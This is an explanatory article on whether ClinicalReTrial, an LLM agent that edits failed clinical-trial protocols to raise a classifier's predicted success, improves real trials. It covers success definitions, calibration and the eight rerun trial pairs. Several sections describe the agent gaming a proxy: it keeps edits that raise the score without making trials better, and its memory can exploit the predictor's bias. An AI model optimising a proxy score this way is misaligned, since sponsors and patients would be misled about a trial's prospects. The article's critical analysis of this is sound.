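# Do clinical trial redesigns by LLM agents that raise predicted success improve real results?

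## Clinical trials, success predictors and what a redesign changes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a protocol, a written plan that sets who may join, what they receive, what the investigators measure and how they judge the result. Roughly 10% of drugs that enter trials win approval, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026). Some of the rest are ineffective or harmful, and others are tested in trials that never find enough patients. Researchers have therefore trained models, called outcome predictors, on the records of past trials to estimate how likely a new trial is to succeed before it starts.

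A newer kind of system also changes the trial protocol. A large language model (LLM), a program that reads and writes text, rewrites the protocol, the predictor scores the new version, and the system keeps the edits that raise the score. An LLM that works through a task in steps like this is called an agent. *ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks the redesign with the highest predicted chance of success. The predicted gain, written Δp, is the predictor's probability of success for the redesign minus its probability for the original.

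No sponsor appears to have run a trial redesigned by such an agent and compared the result with the prediction, so there is only indirect evidence on whether a positive Δp means the real trial is more likely to succeed. The strength of that evidence depends on what a protocol controls and on how the predictor's training records defined success.

### What a protocol fixes

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) is the international guideline on what a trial protocol should contain. It lists 34 minimum items, from funding to the care of participants after the trial, but most of what a redesign can usefully change is in a few of them. Eligibility criteria decide who may join. The dose is how much of the drug participants take, how often and for how long. The comparator is what the other group gets, such as a placebo, an existing drug or usual care. The primary endpoint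 is the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeds. Under the guideline, a protocol should specify it in detail, including the time point and whether the analysis uses a final value or a change from the start. To set the sample size, which depends on these other choices, investigators guess how often the event will occur in the comparator group and how much the drug will change that, then calculate how many patients they need to tell such a difference from chance.

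FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients from the US drug regulator, describes four phases of drug trials. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much of the drug the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients with the disease, mostly to gather more safety data and help shape the next protocol. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, to show whether the treatment helps. Phase 4 follows several thousand people after approval.

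Redesign tools sort failures into three modes: poor enrolment, safety and lack of efficacy. How common each is depends heavily on which trials one counts. In *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026) examined 367 trials at German and Californian university hospitals that had ended early. Slow recruitment stopped 48% of them, evidence that the treatment would not work stopped 9%, and evidence of harm stopped 4%. In *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States*, toxicity and lack of efficacy together account for 12% of 1,975 cancer trials that ended early. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports nearly the same figure, 12.7%, for stopped trials in general, but also gives an estimate that 79% of failures are due to efficacy or safety.

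The two figures are compatible, because trials of ineffective drugs often run to completion, while trials that can't recruit enough patients stop early. But if a model learns about failure from trials that stopped early, its training data will include many recruitment problems and comparatively few ineffective drugs.

### Four things called success

The plainest meaning of success is that the trial ran to completion, with every participant making the last planned visit. Completion doesn't tell us what the trial found. According to industry figures in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026), 254 trials in non-small cell lung cancer finished in 2025, and 90 of them are on record as having met their primary endpoint. Some of the others have not disclosed a result. Stopping early isn't always bad news either, since four of the 367 trials that Yerunkar and colleagues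 examined stopped because the treatment was evidently working.

The second meaning of success is meeting the primary endpoint. *HINT* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an early general-purpose predictor, counted a trial as a success if the p-value for its primary outcome was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug did nothing. A large enough trial can produce a p-value below 0.05 even when the effect is too small for any patient to notice.

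The third event is approval, which depends on more than one trial and on a regulator's judgement of harms against benefits. The fourth is that patients end up better off. They may not, even after approval, if for example the endpoint was a laboratory value that turns out to have little to do with how people feel or how long they live.

Data sets mix these meanings. *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues, 2024) defines success as meeting the primary endpoint and being able to move on to the next stage, which for phase 3 means approval. Its rules also label every terminated trial a failure, including any stopped early because the drug worked.

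Some trials should fail. If a drug doesn't work, a good protocol shows that, and an edit that raises the odds of a positive result makes the trial worse.

An invented example shows how these meanings can differ. A phase 3 trial of an asthma drug plans to enrol 900 patients, half on the drug and half on placebo, and count how many have a severe attack within a year. Suppose 20% of the placebo patients would have one and the drug cuts that by a quarter, to 15%. The trial then has only about a 51% chance of meeting its endpoint with a statistically significant result. An agent then restricts eligibility to patients with several recent attacks. In this group, 40% of placebo patients would have a severe attack within the year, and the drug again cuts the risk by a quarter, to 30%. With 900 of these patients, the trial has an 89% chance of meeting its endpoint.

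Despite the large apparent improvement, the drug prevents a quarter of attacks under either protocol, and the new rule slows recruitment. If one candidate in six qualifies under it, the hospitals will have 150 patients by the time they would have had 900. If the sponsor stops then, the terminated trial has about a 25% chance of a significant result. If the sponsor waits for all 900, the trial will probably be positive and may lead to approval for severe asthma only, but it will provide no evidence about other patients.

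Other edits involve different trade-offs. Measuring success with a breathing test at twelve weeks instead of by counting attacks would make the trial shorter and easier to finish, but it would not show whether patients have fewer attacks. Dropping an exclusion for heart disease would speed up enrolment but might admit the people whom the drug harms. A single "probability of success" can rise in all of these cases without indicating which kind of success has become more likely.

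### How a predictor learns from old trials

The data for predicting trial success come mostly from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, which held more than 480,000 records in February 2024. *TrialBench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a typical procedure to turn these records into data sets for machine learning. It kept only the fields available before a trial starts, such as the disease, the drug's molecular structure, the phase and the text of the eligibility criteria, and then labelled each trial with an outcome.

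For failed trials, the outcome came from a registry field in which sponsors explain why a trial stopped. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort these explanations, ten at a time, into poor enrolment, safety, lack of efficacy and "other". They dropped the "other" category, which covers lack of money and changes of company strategy, because such causes are generally unpredictable. The remaining failures and the successful trials made up a data set of about 41,000 trials. A learning algorithm looks for patterns associated with each outcome in 80% of the trials and is tested on the other 20%.

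The explanations contain little information. Sponsors have 160 characters, and among the terminated trials that Yerunkar and colleagues read, 10% gave no reason and another 3% gave one too vague for human readers to classify. Models also perform poorly at predicting the resulting categories. In *AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success*, a 2025 conference abstract, Grigolon, Lima and colleagues report F1 scores under 0.50 for identifying the cause of failure on this benchmark. F1 combines precision (what share of the trials that a model puts in a category belong there) with recall (what share of the trials that belong there the model finds), and a perfect score is 1.

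### Ranking trials and giving probabilities

Discrimination is how well a predictor ranks successful trials above failed ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Many papers on trial prediction report the precision-recall AUC (PR-AUC) instead. Lowering the score at which a trial counts as a predicted success raises recall but usually reduces precision, and the PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A predictor that guesses at random has a PR-AUC of about the share of successes in the test set, so a PR-AUC of 0.6 is respectable if four in ten trials succeed but no better than guessing if six in ten do.

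Separately, a predictor is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often trials succeed. For example, about 70% of the trials it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Suppose a predictor scores ten trials as follows.

| Trial | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
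| Succeeded? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Every successful trial has a higher forecast than every failed one, so the AUC and PR-AUC are both 1. But the average forecast is 89%, and only 30% of the trials succeeded. A sponsor who funded trial J because of its 80% forecast would have been misled.

The Brier score picks this up. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0:

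Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast for trial i, yᵢ its outcome and N the number of trials. Lower is better. The ten forecasts score 0.52. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials and wrote down 30% for each would score 0.21, and someone who wrote down 50% would score 0.25.

This matters for a redesign tool because Δp is a difference between two probabilities. An edit that raised trial J from 80% to 92% would have a predicted gain of 12 points but, judging by these ten trials, would not improve its prospects. Raising trial D from 92% to 94% would be a gain of only 2 points, but among these trials it would move D from a score at which trials failed to one at which they succeeded. Adjusting the forecasts to match observed frequencies can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking, but it would not show whether an edit changes a trial's outcome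 or only makes the protocol resemble those of successful trials.

### From forecasting to suggesting edits

Early predictors were built to forecast outcomes, not to improve trial designs. PrOCTOR, from 2016, used a drug's chemistry and biological targets to estimate whether it would prove toxic, with an AUC of 0.83. A 2019 model of drug approval reached 0.78 to 0.81. Knapen and colleagues list its most informative inputs as the outcomes of earlier trials, the sponsor's track record and prior approvals, none of which can be improved by editing a protocol.

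Fu and colleagues' model, HINT, brought in protocol text by combining a trial's eligibility criteria with the drug's molecular structure and the disease. They trained it on trials registered before cut-off dates in 2014 and used it to predict the outcomes of later ones. Its PR-AUC was 0.772 for phase 1, 0.607 for phase 2 and 0.623 for phase 3. Guessing at random would score about 0.64, 0.38 and 0.40, the shares of test trials that succeeded, so HINT improved on guessing least in phase 1, where its score was highest.

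Testing on later trials is stricter than the random split that Chen and colleagues used, in which a model may learn from trials newer than those it predicts. It guards against distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model trained on and those people use it on. Gao and colleagues trained standard models on the older benchmark from Fu and colleagues, where most trials had ended before 2020, and on their own continually updated labels, then tested both on trials completed from 2021 to 2024. The models trained on the updated labels did better in every year and every phase. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to distribution shift, though their data set is also about ten times as large, which probably helped.

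*Improving clinical trial design using interpretable machine learning* (Kavalci and Hartshorn, 2023) took the step from forecasting to advice. Kavalci and Hartshorn, working at the London company Lindus Health, trained a model to predict whether a trial would finish or stop early, so success meant only completion. The model's inputs included the number of sites and endpoints and thousands of features drawn from eligibility criteria. The AUC was 0.80 across all phases and between 0.72 and 0.76 for single-phase models.

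Kavalci and Hartshorn then added SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. If a new protocol scores badly, SHAP identifies the features that lowered the score, a clinician edits the protocol, and the model scores it again. The cycle repeats until the model predicts success. Sometimes the identified features make sense, as when a criterion that weighs heavily towards failure may point to trouble with recruitment. But in one trial that the model got wrong, the influential features included the mere presence of an age criterion, and Kavalci and Hartshorn concede that it is hard to see how a trial designer should respond to that.

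The model's predicted probabilities also need careful interpretation. About 15% of the trials in the data had failed, but the training set kept only as many completed trials as failed ones. A model trained this way can still rank trials by risk, but it will give a trial with an ordinary 85% chance of finishing a score near 50% unless someone corrects for the discarded trials, and the paper describes no correction. A clinician who keeps editing a protocol until its score clears a threshold may therefore be fixing a trial that was never at unusual risk. The paper also doesn't follow any trial whose protocol someone changed on the model's advice. Its test set consists of trials that had already finished or stopped under the protocols their sponsors had chosen.

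## ClinicalReTrial: an agent that edits failed protocols to raise a predicted score

Kavalci and Hartshorn's model showed a clinician which features had lowered a protocol's score, but the clinician had to make any edits. In ClinicalReTrial, a system by Xing, Wu and colleagues, a language model does the editing. The system takes a failed trial, looks for what went wrong, writes changes to the protocol and keeps the ones that a predictor scores well. The language model is GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably write better edits, but the same predictor's scores would still determine which ones are kept.

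### One protocol through the loop

One of Xing and colleagues' examples is a 2011 phase 3 trial of mapracorat, an anti-inflammatory eye medicine, in people who had just had cataract surgery. The sponsor, Bausch & Lomb, could not enrol patients fast enough. One likely reason was an entry rule that required anyone with cataracts in both eyes to put off surgery on the second eye until the study was over.

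The agent starts from the trial's registry record, which gives the phase, disease, drug, dose, eligibility criteria and primary outcome. The record also gives the failure mode, which for this trial was enrolment, so the agent only has to identify which parts of the protocol caused the failure.

The language model sorts every eligibility criterion into one of four types. A participation barrier is a practical hurdle, such as a waiting period. A safety exclusion keeps out people the drug might harm. A selection criterion defines the disease or procedure under study, and an enrichment criterion picks out patients who are likely to respond. The model scores each criterion from 0 to 1 for each type. In the sample output that Xing and colleagues include with the prompt, the waiting rule gets 0.92 as a barrier and 0.05 as a safety exclusion. These scores are sensible, but they are the model's estimates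 and are not based on a count of patients who refused to wait.

Next the model checks whether the criteria admit patients in whom the drug could show an effect. In the sample output for this step, the criteria describe people having cataract surgery but do not require them to have much inflammation, so the model proposes requiring a minimum number of inflammatory cells in the front chamber of the eye, measured within seven days of enrolment. It then rates each possible change for its effect on enrolment, on the drug's measured benefit and on safety, and recommends keeping, modifying, deleting or adding the item. These actions do not cover sample size, so the agent can't formally propose enrolling more people.

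In a second step, the model writes several versions of each edit, typically three to five. One sample version of the waiting rule requires no waiting period between the two operations, and another allows surgery on the second eye at any time during the study. A hospital would treat the two versions identically, but the predictor may score them differently because their wording differs.

The instructions for this step depend on why the trial failed. After a safety failure, the model should cut the dose by 25% to 50%, split it into smaller doses or schedule breaks. After an efficacy failure, it should raise the dose, add a biomarker test that selects likely responders, or switch to a more feasible endpoint. Switching endpoints carries the same risk as the breathing test in the asthma example. Some of the instructions also conflict. The safety prompt requires a dose of at least 60% of the original,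 to preserve the drug's effect, but its example of an excellent edit cuts the dose from 100 mg a day to 50 mg.

Before the predictor scores an edit, another language-model step checks whether the edit is safe and medically sensible. The model reads the proposal alongside passages retrieved from a drug database, a disease database and PubMed, an index of medical papers. In a trial of labetalol for high blood pressure in pregnancy, the agent considered weakening a rule that excluded people with persistent asthma. The retrieved text listed bronchospasm, a sudden narrowing of the airways, among the drug's risks, and the check kept the rule. In the same trial, the check rejected a proposal to diagnose high blood pressure from a single severe reading because two retrieved papers supported repeated measurements.

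A third example is less convincing. In a diabetes trial of liraglutide, the agent proposed excluding people with reduced kidney function. The check rejected this as too broad, based on heart attacks among the trial's adverse events and guidelines on managing cardiovascular risk in diabetes. Neither shows whether liraglutide is safe for people with reduced kidney function. Retrieval can catch an edit that contradicts well-known medical advice, as it did for labetalol, but it helps little when the retrieved text is about something else.

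The edits that pass go into candidate redesigns, each a full protocol with one or more changes, and the predictor scores every candidate. The results go into two kinds of memory. One holds feedback from earlier rounds on the same trial, so the next prompt shows previous versions of each criterion, labelled from "excellent" to "banned". The other stores patterns that worked on one trial for use on others. A separate pool keeps successful edits for reuse. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

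Xing and colleagues show three rounds of the agent's edits to the mapracorat trial. Deleting the waiting rule raised the score, and the agent also added the minimum level of inflammation. Requiring a certain level of pain at screening lowered the score, as did excluding people with serious eye conditions. The sponsor later reran this trial with its own changes.

### The objective and the reward for an edit

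Write x for the original protocol, C for the set of candidates and M for the predictor that matches the trial's failure mode. The agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted probability of success:

x* = argmax M(x′), over all x′ in C

The predicted gain is then

Δp = M(x*) − M(x)

Each edit also receives a reward, which is its share of the predicted gain. If a candidate contains only one edit e, the whole gain belongs to that edit:

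r(e) = M(x with e) − M(x)

Dividing the gain is harder when a candidate contains several edits, because their effects on the score may not add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original protocol scores 0.52. Deleting the waiting rule alone raises the score to 0.57, adding the inflammation criterion alone raises it to 0.53, and doing both raises it to 0.61. The separate gains total 0.06, but the joint gain is 0.09. The extra 0.03 depends on having both edits in the protocol, so any rule for dividing it between them is partly arbitrary. This matters in later rounds because the agent reuses edits that received high rewards, possibly in protocols that lack the other edit.

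A larger problem is that the objective includes only the score for the failure being repaired, such as enrolment or safety. When the agent repairs a safety failure, a new exclusion might make the trial look safer but make patients harder to find, and the safety score would not fall as a result. The language model does rate such trade-offs when it diagnoses the trial, but its ratings are not part of M. In the mapracorat example, the exclusion for serious eye conditions lowered the enrolment score, though a doctor might still want it.

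### The "simulation environment"

The predictor, which Xing and colleagues call a simulation environment, consists of three classifiers, one per failure mode. Each converts a protocol's description into a number between 0 and 1. The system does not model patients taking a drug, improving, falling ill or dropping out. The classifiers use LightGBM, software that fits many small decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting some of the errors of those before it.

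The description consists of 6,173 numbers. Six blocks of 768 numbers each represent the text of the study design, dose, intervention, condition, inclusion criteria and exclusion criteria. Two more blocks of the same size represent the drug's molecular structure and the disease's place in a standard classification. The last 29 numbers cover simple facts such as age limits and categories of trial. Edits that don't change the drug or disease leave their two blocks, a quarter of the inputs, unchanged. The agent can rewrite the primary endpoint, and some rewrites raise the predicted score, but the endpoint has no block of its own. It presumably enters through the study-design text.

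BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, produces the text blocks. It converts each eligibility criterion into 768 numbers, and the system keeps the largest value at each position. If three criteria have values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 at some position, the block records 0.7. Deleting the third criterion leaves that number unchanged, while deleting the second lowers it to 0.4. Adding a criterion can never lower these numbers, and deleting one can never raise them. So an edit can affect the prediction only if its sentence has the largest value at a position the trees use. The number of patients the sentence admits or excludes affects the prediction only to the extent that BioBERT's numbers reflect it.

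Xing and colleagues masked the inclusion criteria of a trial for people with narrowed neck arteries, one line at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The line about stroke accounted for 25% of the total change and the line about transient ischaemic attacks, or mini-strokes, for 20%. The researchers see this as evidence that the model gives priority to the severity of disease. But the line requiring written informed consent, which almost every trial has, accounted for 5% and the heading "Inclusion Criteria" for 3%, though neither gives a sponsor any reason to expect success or failure.

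### Where the labels come from

The classifiers were trained on 20,769 trials from TrialBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from registry records. That is about half of the benchmark's data set on failure reasons, and it matches the number of phase 1 to 4 trials in that set. Of the 20,769 trials, 47.8% succeeded, 34.8% failed because of enrolment, 10.7% because of efficacy and 6.7% because of safety.

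Chen and colleagues told ChatGPT to label each failure with a single category number and give no reasons, so readers can't see how it resolved unclear cases. A trial stopped because of both slow recruitment and disappointing early results would be counted under only one of those causes. No category was meant for trials that stopped early because the drug was clearly working.

Chen and colleagues took the successful trials from a different source, a public subset of TrialTrove, which is a commercial database of trial results. If that subset over-represents certain companies, diseases or years, a classifier can separate successes from failures partly by detecting those characteristics. Editing a protocol to look more like the trials in the subset would then raise its score whether or not the edit made the trial more likely to succeed.

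Only trials that stopped early have a stated reason for stopping, so an efficacy failure in this data set is a trial that was stopped because the drug did not seem to work. This category excludes trials that ran to the end but missed their primary endpoint, and it is unclear how the data set treats them. Xing and colleagues describe the successes as trials that completed without early termination or major protocol violations. By that description, a completed trial that found a drug useless could count as a success, and an edit that helped it reach completion would count as an improvement.

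### How well the classifiers rank trials

Each classifier distinguishes successful trials from those with one kind of failure. The table shows its results beside the share of its trials that succeeded, which is roughly the PR-AUC that random guessing would give.

| Failure mode | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.58 |
| Safety | 0.656 | 0.925 | 0.88 |
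| Efficacy | 0.746 | 0.914 | 0.82 |

The shares come from the full data set and may differ somewhat in the test set. The safety classifier has the highest PR-AUC, 0.925, but the lowest ROC-AUC. Based on these shares, guessing would give it a PR-AUC of about 0.88. Given one successful trial and one safety failure, it ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Xing and colleagues cite PR-AUCs above 0.75 as evidence of strong performance for all three classifiers, but a PR-AUC of 0.75 from the safety classifier would be worse than guessing.

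The classifiers do have predictive power, and they beat the available alternatives. In predicting efficacy failures, the boosted trees had a ROC-AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.665 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. In an earlier version of the paper, Xing and colleagues also reported results for the harder task of sorting trials into all four categories at once. On that task, the trees had a ROC-AUC of 0.633 in phase 1, 0.662 in phase 2 and 0.669 in phase 3, but only 0.543 in phase 4, which is close to chance.

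This four-way task is difficult, and the benchmark's own baseline seems to have given every phase 2 trial the same answer. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.431 and an average recall of 0.25 for these trials. A model that put every trial in one category would have a recall of 1 for that category and 0 for the other three, which averages 0.25. Its average precision would be a quarter of its accuracy, or 0.108, which also matches the reported figure. Beating this baseline is progress, but it is a low standard for a tool meant to choose between two versions of one protocol.

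These ROC-AUCs measure how well the classifiers rank different trials, which vary in drug, disease, sponsor and phase, not how well they choose between versions of one protocol. A classifier may do well because trials for some diseases and drugs fail more often than others. Those differences can't help it choose between two versions of the mapracorat protocol, which share the same drug and disease. The table doesn't show how often the classifiers would pick the better of two protocols for the same drug, and the registry contains few cases from which to calculate it.

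### The time split

Chen and colleagues split their data at random. Xing and colleagues write that they split the trials chronologically by completion year, but they do not give the cutoff year. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, which covers a related predictor, lists a split date for each phase, such as 13 August 2014 for phase 1 and 20 March 2014 for phase 2. With such dates, another group can recreate the split and check the test.

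Splitting the data by completion year is also imperfect, because the classifier can learn from results that weren't available when a test trial was planned. If the boundary were the end of 2015, for example, a trial that ran from 2011 to 2016 would be in the test set, and the training set could include trials that finished in 2014. Splitting by start date, and training only on outcomes known before the test trials started, would come closer to what a sponsor knows when designing a protocol.

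A date split doesn't remove every source of hindsight either. Chen and colleagues list the number of patients recruited, "real/expected", among the benchmark's numerical features, and a real count could reveal an enrolment failure.

### The test on 60 failed trials

To test the agent, Xing and colleagues drew 60 failed trials from the test set, 20 for each failure mode. Eight were phase 1 trials, 27 phase 2, 15 phase 3 and 10 phase 4. The predictor gave the original protocols an average success probability of 0.705 and the redesigns 0.779. After editing, 34 of the 60 trials (56.7%) counted as predicted successes.

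ClinicalReTrial counts a protocol as a predicted success if its score passes a cutoff, which is 0.6 for enrolment, 0.9 for safety and 0.85 for efficacy. The cutoffs differ because each is set only two or three percentage points above the share of trials that succeed in the data for that failure mode. The agent can therefore turn a failure into a predicted success by raising its predicted chance to just above that of an average trial in that classifier's data.

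The average starting score was 0.705, even though all 60 trials had failed. If the predictor had simply given each trial the success rate for its failure mode, the average would have been about 0.76. Using the details of the 60 protocols therefore lowered the average forecast by only five or six percentage points. The redesigns raised it by more than that, to slightly above the score for an average trial.

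The earlier version of the paper reports a test of the same size with a less effective agent and gives results by failure mode. The agent's mean gain was 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 7.4. That interval reflects how much the gain varied from trial to trial, but not errors in the predictor, which could bias every gain in the same direction.

| Failure mode | Mean score before editing | Mean gain | Trials with any gain | Trials past the cutoff |
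|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.506 | 5.8 points | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Safety | 0.791 | 7.0 points | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Efficacy | 0.813 | 4.0 points | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The agent found nothing to change in four of the efficacy failures, so the scores and gains in that row cover 16 trials. Xing and colleagues say the gain is small because protocol changes sometimes can't rescue a drug that doesn't work, which is reasonable. Yet efficacy failures passed the cutoff most often, and safety failures, which had the largest mean gain, passed it least often. The distance to the cutoff probably explains this. If the earlier version used the same cutoffs, the average efficacy failure started about 4 points short of its cutoff and the average safety failure about 11 points short. Some efficacy failures may even have been above 0.85 before the agent edited them. The number of trials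 that pass therefore depends heavily on their starting scores and the cutoff.

The earlier figures are also inconsistent. The safety trials average 0.791 before editing and 0.831 after, a rise of 4.0 points, but the mean gain in the same row is 7.0. For all trials, the average rises from 0.695 to 0.730, or 3.5 points, but the stated gain is 5.7. Xing and colleagues do not explain the difference. In the latest version, the averages and the gain agree.

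The latest version of ClinicalReTrial reports that 34 of 60 trials (56.7%) became predicted successes, up from 22 of 60 (36.7%) in the earlier version, so the system improved by the predictor's own measure. The earlier version also reports that 83.3% of trials improved, but that figure isn't comparable with the 56.7%. It counts any rise in the score, however small, and an agent that tries many edits and keeps the best will nearly always raise the score at least slightly.

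### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

Xing and colleagues write that the classifiers have "well-calibrated probability estimates" and give this as one reason to use them as a stand-in for real trial outcomes. But they report neither a Brier score nor a reliability curve, which groups trials by predicted probability and shows what share of each group succeeded. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC don't measure calibration because they depend only on the order of the scores.

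The high scores of the 60 failed trials do not disprove the claim. If 88% of trials in a data set succeed and a predictor can barely distinguish successes from failures, a calibrated forecast for nearly every trial is close to 88%, including those that go on to fail. The average starting scores in the earlier version, 0.506, 0.791 and 0.813, are all below the shares of successful trials. A calibrated but weak predictor should produce this pattern, but one with badly distorted probabilities could too. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes, across both successes and failures, could show whether the predictor is calibrated.

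Even perfect calibration would leave the numbers open to misreading, because each classifier ignores the other two ways to fail. A safety score of 0.88 means that a trial has an 88% chance of success if the only alternative is a safety failure. To get the chance of success with all three failure modes in play, one can combine the scores. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are calibrated probabilities from the enrolment, safety and efficacy classifiers, then

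P(success) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂ + (1 − p₃)/p₃)

Each fraction is the number of failures of one kind per success. With the average values of 0.58, 0.88 and 0.82, the formula gives 48%, the share of successes in the whole data set.

The predicted gains shrink when classifier scores are converted to an overall chance of success. A trial with the average starting score for a safety failure, 0.791, and average scores on the other two classifiers has about a 45% overall chance of success. Raising its safety score by 7 points, the mean gain in the earlier version, increases that chance to about 47%, assuming the edit does not harm enrolment or efficacy. The estimate also excludes trials that stop for business reasons, because they are not in the data set.

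### Memory, cost and stated limits

Xing and colleagues tested the agent's parts by removing them one at a time. In the earlier version, they did this on 10 trials that had failed because of enrolment, running each trial under every condition. The full system gained 5.7 points after five rounds, compared with 3.8 without memory and 4.5 without the pool of reusable edits. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small number of trials. Memory already helped in the first round, when the gain was 3.7 points with it and 2.4 without, presumably because the agent could draw on patterns from other trials.

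About two thirds of the full system's gain came in that first round. Later rounds added less, although roughly five in six trials used all five. The experiment shows that memory helps the agent find protocols that the predictor scores highly. Memory stores patterns that raised scores before, so it would also help the agent exploit any consistent bias in the predictor.

Xing and colleagues report in the latest version that the agent costs $0.156 per trial to run. At that rate, a thousand trials would cost $156, so it is odd that they cite computing costs as their reason for testing only 60. A larger sample would give more reliable results for each failure mode and phase, though those results would still only measure changes in the predictor's scores.

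The first limitation listed in the ClinicalReTrial paper is the predictor, whose errors can produce false signs of improvement and hide edits that would have helped. The researchers suggest replacing it with more accurate models as they appear. The agent also may not work well for new types of drug, rare diseases or unusual trial designs, because it learned from past trials. When the researchers compared its proposals with the changes that sponsors made when they redesigned and reran failed trials, they found that the agent struggles with practical details, such as which biomarker to use, and tends to make protocols more complicated when a simpler one would do better.

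Xing and colleagues describe the system as support for trial designers and say that qualified medical professionals should review every change it proposes. They also say the system needs prospective validation with trial sponsors before anyone deploys it.

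## Eight failed trials that were rerun: the agent's edits and the sponsors' changes

After a trial fails, sponsors sometimes change the protocol and succeed in a later trial. ClinicalReTrial tries to automate these changes. Xing and colleagues collected eight pairs of failed and later successful trials, gave the agent the failed protocols, and compared its edits with the sponsors' changes. They marked each edit as a match, a partial match (the same aim as the sponsor's but different details), or a miss. For many edits they also reported the reward, where +0.05 means five percentage points.

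This comparison tests both the language model, which proposes edits, and the predictor, which ranks them. If the model proposes the sponsor's fix but the predictor ranks it last, the agent has matched the sponsor, but Δp played no part in the match. The rankings are therefore more direct evidence of the value of a predicted gain than the matches are.

The eight drugs are liraglutide for type 2 diabetes, mapracorat for inflammation after cataract surgery, Mircera and daprodustat for anaemia in kidney disease, stannsoporfin for jaundice in newborns, brivaracetam for epilepsy, dexmedetomidine for pain after foot surgery, and EXPAREL (a slow-release local anaesthetic) for pain after abdominal surgery. The table shows four of the pairs.

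| Drug | Why the trial failed | Sponsor's main changes | Agent's main edits | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapracorat | Slow enrolment | Deleted the rule about delaying surgery on the second eye; required a minimum level of inflammation | The same two changes | Positive for deleting the rule; negative for excluding people with serious eye conditions |
| Brivaracetam | Lack of efficacy | Let participants keep their existing drugs; added a placebo group; raised the doses; required a minimum number of seizures | Raised the doses; required a minimum number of seizures | +0.072 for the doses; +0.001 for the seizure minimum |
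| Dexmedetomidine | Lack of efficacy | Enrolled 168 people instead of 95, in two groups instead of three | Replaced the endpoint; dropped the lower dose | +0.055 for the endpoint; +0.038 for dropping the dose |
| EXPAREL | Bleeding after surgery | Halved the dose; measured drug levels in the blood; moved to a different operation | Halved the dose; measured drug levels in the blood; added exclusions | None reported |

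### Liraglutide: a "failed" trial that met its endpoint

Liraglutide is the pair in which the agent's edits broadly match the sponsor's changes. LEAD-3 compared two doses of liraglutide with an older diabetes drug, glimepiride, in 746 people. Its primary endpoint was the change after 52 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous few months. It is an odd example of a failed trial, because Garber, Henry and colleagues (2011) report in *Liraglutide, a once-daily human glucagon-like peptide 1 analogue, provides sustained improvements* that liraglutide lowered HbA1c more than glimepiride did.

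After two years, liraglutide was still lowering HbA1c more than glimepiride. Across all participants, HbA1c had fallen by 0.3 percentage points on glimepiride, 0.6 on the lower dose of liraglutide and 0.9 on the higher dose. Many people had left the trial by then, so Garber and colleagues used each person's last measurement in place of the missing ones. The differences between the drugs were similar when they analysed only those who completed both years.

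The failure recorded in the registry came later, when Novo Nordisk, the sponsor, stopped the trial at week 195. It had planned to follow participants for five years, with everyone knowing after the first year which drug they were taking. According to a copy of the registry record, trials.co's *To Evaluate the Effect of Liraglutide Versus Glimepiride (Amaryl®) on Haemoglobin A1c*, too few people remained to give reasonable statistical power. The trial's official status is therefore "terminated".

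Attrition ended this trial, and none of the agent's three failure modes describes that. The closest is probably poor enrolment, but the sponsor had no trouble recruiting people. Of the 746 participants, 487 completed the first year and 321 the second. Some left because the protocol required investigators to withdraw anyone whose fasting glucose stayed too high. During the second year, "ineffective therapy" was the most common reason for withdrawal in the glimepiride group. Part of the attrition was therefore a sign that glimepiride, the comparator, was doing badly.

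LEAD-3, which ClinicalReTrial treats as a failed trial to repair, also helped bring liraglutide to market. *Liraglutide Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* counts it among the drug's five registration studies, the trials a company relies on when it applies for approval. *Emerging Role of GLP-1 Agonists in Obesity* describes liraglutide as the first daily injectable drug of its class approved for type 2 diabetes.

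Novo Nordisk's earlier trial did not fail by the measure the company had chosen in advance, so the changes in its later trial did not rescue a failed test of the drug. The agent's agreement with the later design may show that it can reproduce what diabetes trials typically look like, but it can't show that the agent can turn a failed trial into a successful one.

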